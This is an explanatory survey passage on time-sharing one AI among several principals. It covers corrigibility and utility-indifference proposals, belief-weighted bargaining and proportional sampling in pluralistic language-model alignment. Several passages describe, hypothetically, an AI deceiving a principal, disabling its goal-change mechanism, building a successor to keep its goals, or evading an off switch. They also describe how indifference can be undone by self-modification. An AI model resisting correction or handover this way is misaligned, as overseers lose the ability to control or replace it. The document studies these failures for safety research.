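Under time-sharing, the AI pursues A's goals in year one and B's in year two. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an expected-utility maximiser would resist the switch. Such an agent usually expects to achieve more of its current goal if it keeps pursuing it, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, even if it knows that its designers always intended the change.

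At the end of year one in the three-principal example, A is due four more years, or 400 units. If the AI never hands over, A's project gets 900. An AI that cares only about A's project would therefore give up nearly 500 units to stop the schedule. It might deceive B, disable the mechanism that changes its goals, or build a second AI that keeps A's goals permanently. If it couldn't prevent the handover, it could still take on debts and sign long contracts beforehand, as human governments do to bind their successors. The AI is also harder to remove than a politician who refuses to leave, because the principals are relying on it to carry out the handover.

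Soares and colleagues argue that penalising the AI for interfering would not be a reliable remedy, because the AI would still benefit from keeping its goals and so would look for some kind of interference that the penalty didn't cover.

Another idea is to give the AI a combined goal that counts A's score if there is no handover and B's score if there is one. The AI will then try to bring about whichever case has the higher expected score. If it expects 900 from staying with A and 300 from switching to B, it will try to prevent the handover. Multiplying all of B's scores by ten doesn't change B's preferences, but it raises the 300 to 3,000, so the AI will now try to bring the handover forward. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for an AI with an off switch. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the AI may give up some reward to keep anyone from pressing the switch,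 and if it is too high, the AI may do the same to get the switch pressed.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a case where an agent prepares too much for its next task. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, and later sells alcohol to anyone with a wristband. Half the customers are under age, appearances are right two-thirds of the time, and humans check 1 per cent of customers. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, its expected reward from both jobs is about 0.50 per customer. If it gives them to everybody, the expected reward is 0.99, so it does that, and under-age customers can buy alcohol.

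### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) proposed removing the AI's motive to interfere by making it equally satisfied with either of an event's two possible results, such as handover or no handover. For each possible history up to the event, the designers compare the AI's expected utility after each result and add the difference to the lower one. If the AI expects 900 units for A without a handover and 400 with one, they add 500 to the utility of every outcome that includes the handover. Both results are then worth 900, so the AI gains nothing by changing their probabilities. *Proper value learning through indifference* describes this kind of adjustment as compensating the AI, in utility, for a change of values.

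Armstrong's definition suits a random draw better than a fixed schedule. He recommends using an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI cannot shift. If the AI works out that one result is impossible, calculating the correction may involve dividing zero by zero. A fixed schedule could cause this problem because the handover is supposed to be certain, which makes "no handover" impossible.

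Armstrong and O'Rourke's later version avoids this problem. At the moment of the switch, the agent receives a one-off reward equal to what it could have expected under its old goals minus what it now expects under its new ones. They prove that the agent then acts in the best way for its old goals before the switch and for its new goals after it. The concert robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later serves anyone who has one.

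For a shared AI, this would remove much of the incentive to act early. During A's turn, the AI plans as if A's goals would last, so in the earlier borrowing example it would borrow nothing from next year. But it also ignores handovers when it should prepare for them. In A's final turn, it might start a three-year building project that B and C will abandon. It might also sign a ten-year contract because long contracts are cheaper, without intending to bind B.

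Indifference is also fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete the one-off reward from its own code without expecting to lose anything. They suggest changing the formula slightly so that the agent has a small stake in keeping the reward. Armstrong had already warned that a self-improving AI might not preserve its indifference, or might find other ways to defeat the purpose of that indifference.

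When the compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that compensates an AI for shutting down based on what it would expect once it reached the off switch. The AI may still do better by avoiding the switch or by turning itself into an agent without one. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference leads an AI to obey shutdown instructions only under several assumptions, including that its indifference leaves humans alert and still able to turn off the AI and any agents it has created.

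An indifferent AI has no reason to break or repair the handover mechanism. If the channel through which B takes control fails during A's turn, the AI will fix it only if that helps A. B needs an AI that will keep the channel working even when that doesn't help A. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions, even for the simpler problem of an off switch.

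### One lasting goal

The AI could instead have a single, unchanging goal of following the schedule. Each year, it would do what that year's principal wants, and it would treat the handovers as part of its goal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* makes a similar point about off switches. If an AI's goal includes suspending itself after someone presses a button, we can expect it to write the suspension code if none exists. An AI with the goal of following the schedule would likewise repair B's broken channel.

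Suppose the AI's goal is to maximise the decade's total of A's score in A's years, B's in B's and C's in C's. It can then raise the total by moving resources from one year to another. If B's project yields more per unit than A's, the AI has a reason to save A's units for B's next turn, which is what the robot did when it gave away wristbands. To prevent this, the goal has to cover conduct as well as results. In A's year, the AI must use that year's resources as A would, with no credit for what B achieves later.

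An AI that tries to follow the schedule for as many years as possible could also resist changes to it. If A, B and C all agreed to change the weights in year four, the AI would have a motive to stop them because the change would threaten its goal. The principals can write an amendment procedure into the goal, but then they have to make sure that the AI doesn't try to influence whether they use it.

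*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes a more flexible design, in which the AI consists of many subagents, one for each sequence of instructions that might arrive. Each subagent plans as if its own sequence will arrive. With three principals and ten yearly turns, there are 59,049 possible sequences, while a fixed schedule has only one. The lasting goal is therefore simpler when the principals are sure they won't want to change their plans.

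On this evidence, one AI can carry out time-sharing more reliably with a lasting goal than with a series of goals, if its designers can specify the lasting goal correctly. If they can't, indifference is more useful, because it can adjust rewards that nobody fully understands.

### When principals disagree about the facts

So far the weights have stayed fixed while the AI works. Critch and Russell's cake example showed that this can be inefficient, because Alice and Bob both preferred to bet on the cake's colour. They prove in their main theorem that, when principals start with different beliefs, an AI following an efficient policy judges each option for a principal using that principal's own beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed.

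Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 90 per cent and Bob gave it 10 per cent, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while dividing it scores 20, so Alice gets all of it. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule. If both had given red the same probability, their weights would have stayed equal, and the AI would maximise an ordinary weighted sum.

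The same rule can be combined with the weighted-log objective. Each principal's updated weight is then also its share of the resources. Suppose A, B and C disagree about whether the AI's first experiment will succeed.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Belief that the experiment will succeed | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Share if it succeeds | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Share if it fails | 58% | 12% | 31% |
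| Average share the principal expects | 51% | 42% | 26% |

Each principal expects more than its starting weight, and the expected shares add up to about 120 per cent. This is possible only because the principals disagree about the odds. If they kept fixed shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, all three would pass up a deal they considered good.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this behaviour in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a small agent that moved around a grid representing a frozen lake. The two principals wanted it to reach different goals. Principal 1 believed that its moves always worked, while principal 2 believed that each had a 20 per cent chance of failing. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal. Each successful move reduced principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's by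 a fifth, and after eight consecutive successes the agent turned towards principal 1's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero because it had considered failure impossible.

The experiment also shows why a principal might break the agreement. Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate how much reward principal 2, which lost the bet, still expected. The estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Principal 2 had been happy with the policy at the start, but at that moment it would have gained by withdrawing, so the bet needs enforcement, just as a handover does.

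The fairness of the result is also debatable. A principal that is wrong about the facts loses influence over goals as well as predictions, which Desai and colleagues admit is a little counterintuitive. Citizens with poor information could lose most of their say to better-informed neighbours, even if their claims were equal. The theorem doesn't address that complaint, because it concerns efficiency as the principals see it before the AI starts. It also assumes the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they learned from each other first, they might have little left to bet on.

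Resource partition can produce the same shift through voluntary trade. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, the narrator gives heads a 60 per cent chance and a friend, Kelly, gives it 10 per cent. Each starts with $100 and divides it between bets on heads and tails according to those probabilities. When the coin lands heads, the narrator has $120 and Kelly has $20. Their holdings were equal before the bet and are now in a ratio of 6 to 1, the same as the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads.

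Principals who own their shares can therefore choose how much to risk. If C permanently sets aside half of its 20 per cent and bets only with the rest, its share cannot fall below 10 per cent, however bad its predictions are, but it gives up part of the expected gain.

### Proportional answers from language models

The question is more practical for language models, because one model answers people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term distributional pluralism for a model whose answers match the proportions of answers in a chosen population. If 30 per cent of the population would give an answer, the model should give it about 30 per cent of the time. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), researchers commonly test this by comparing models' answers with opinion surveys.

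The *Roadmap* distinguishes this from two other aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and a steerable one answers from whichever perspective is requested. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, where an earlier system needed a group of models and another to summarise their output.

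An Overton answer resembles a resource partition because several views share the page, but their shares need not be proportional. A reasonable view with 5 per cent support may get as many lines as one with 60 per cent. Steering is closer to giving each user control of their own requests. Of the three, only distributional pluralism ties a view's influence directly to its support.

### Ensembles of reward models

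Standard RLHF works against distributional pluralism, because it trains the language model to favour whichever answer a single reward model scores highest, and an agent that maximises a score gains nothing by choosing at random. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small group of weighted reward models. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that if 70 per cent of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70 per cent of the total weight should prefer it too.

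The method trains the first reward model on the fraction of annotators who chose each answer, rather than only on which answer won. It trains each new model on the errors that the existing models still make, then recalculates all the weights. It doesn't require information about who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models from Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets, which ranged from about 3,200 to 263,000 comparisons. They compared these with the best that any single reward model could do if it always sided with the majority. When annotators split 70/30, such a model in effect predicts 100 per cent agreement and is off by 30 points, while two models weighted 0.7 and 0.3 can match the split exactly. On questions held back from training, groups of two to four models beat the single-model limit on all four datasets, and the gains tapered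 off at around six.

Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate language model on each reward model in the group. A system could then show users several answers, pick the model that suits a particular user, or choose a model at random for each request, with chances equal to the weights. The last option is a repeated lottery in which a program outside the models makes the draw. The experiments tested the reward models but not a complete system that samples between language models.

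Halpern and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated group of reward models stays fairly well calibrated without the models that disagree unusually often with the annotators. Removing those models may be sensible if they would score harmful answers highly, but it is not strictly proportional, because a view that only they represented gets no share.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Matching people's preferences between pairs of answers doesn't guarantee that each group gets its favourite answer often enough. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z. In one population, half the people rank them X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X. In another population, half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations, yet X is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second.

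A group of reward models that copied the first population would be perfectly calibrated for the second. If each request went to a randomly chosen model, half the answers would be X and half Z, and the people who like Y best would never get it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't show how often each answer is people's first choice, and say that measuring this would take richer data, such as full rankings.

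Kim and colleagues face the same obstacle, because random dictatorship would satisfy their proportionality requirement perfectly but no method can learn it from pairwise comparisons alone. Instead, they calculate the largest fraction of people who could rank each answer first. That fraction can't exceed the answer's lowest level of support in any comparison, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to every rival. The model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to that upper limit.

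For X, Y and Z, every upper limit is 50 per cent, so the model gives each answer a third of the time. A group that makes up half the population then gets its favourite two-thirds as often as it is due. No method can guarantee more in this case, because some answer must have a probability of a third or less, and the comparisons are consistent with half the people liking that answer best. In general, Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its due, which is a fifth when there are ten answers.

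Kim and colleagues first tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a random choice 78 per cent of the time, but at least one group never got its favourite. The proportional method won 60 per cent of such comparisons, and the worst-treated group got its favourite 49 per cent as often as proportionality required. One setting shifts probability towards popular answers, which raises the win rate and lowers proportionality. The paper proves that some conflict between the two is unavoidable, because no proportional rule can always choose the answer that beats every other by majority vote.

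They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table compares the most proportional setting with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is measured against the model before this training, and the last column shows how much of what it was due the worst-treated group received.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Worst-treated group |
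|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 62% | 9% |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 86% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76% | 14% |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77% | 13% |
| Style of answer | Proportional | 84% | 50% |
| Style of answer | DPO | 85% | 38% |

The gains are uneven. On the colour task, which used 1,000 simulated people and ten colours, the worst-treated group still got less than a tenth of the share it was due, and the win rate fell sharply. On the expertise task, the two methods performed almost the same. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to noise from having to use another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge which group each answer suited.

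### One answer at a time

If an AI samples a view for each answer, the chosen view gets far less power than the winner of a single lottery would, because it controls only one reply before the next draw. Over millions of requests, the fraction of replies each view controls comes very close to its weight, for the same reason as with frequent draws in the three-principal example. A model that is rewarded within a single reply also has little reason to interfere with the next draw.

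However, a user may see only one draw. If A, B and C's views have their usual weights, one user in five gets C's view, perhaps without learning that most people reject it. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions, and they think sampling is most useful for creative work and recommendations, where variety is valuable.

How often the model draws matters more in longer tasks. With a new draw for every message, all ten replies in a conversation have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of coming from the same view, so the model might recommend a plan in one reply and argue against it in the next. Drawing once per conversation would keep the advice consistent, but each draw would then decide the whole conversation.

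An AI agent that acts in the world faces the same choice with higher stakes. If it drew lots at every step of a task to decide whose view to follow, C would get many chances to delete a file that A and B want to keep, just as yearly draws gave C many chances to flood the valley. Drawing once for the whole task would keep the risk in proportion to C's weight.
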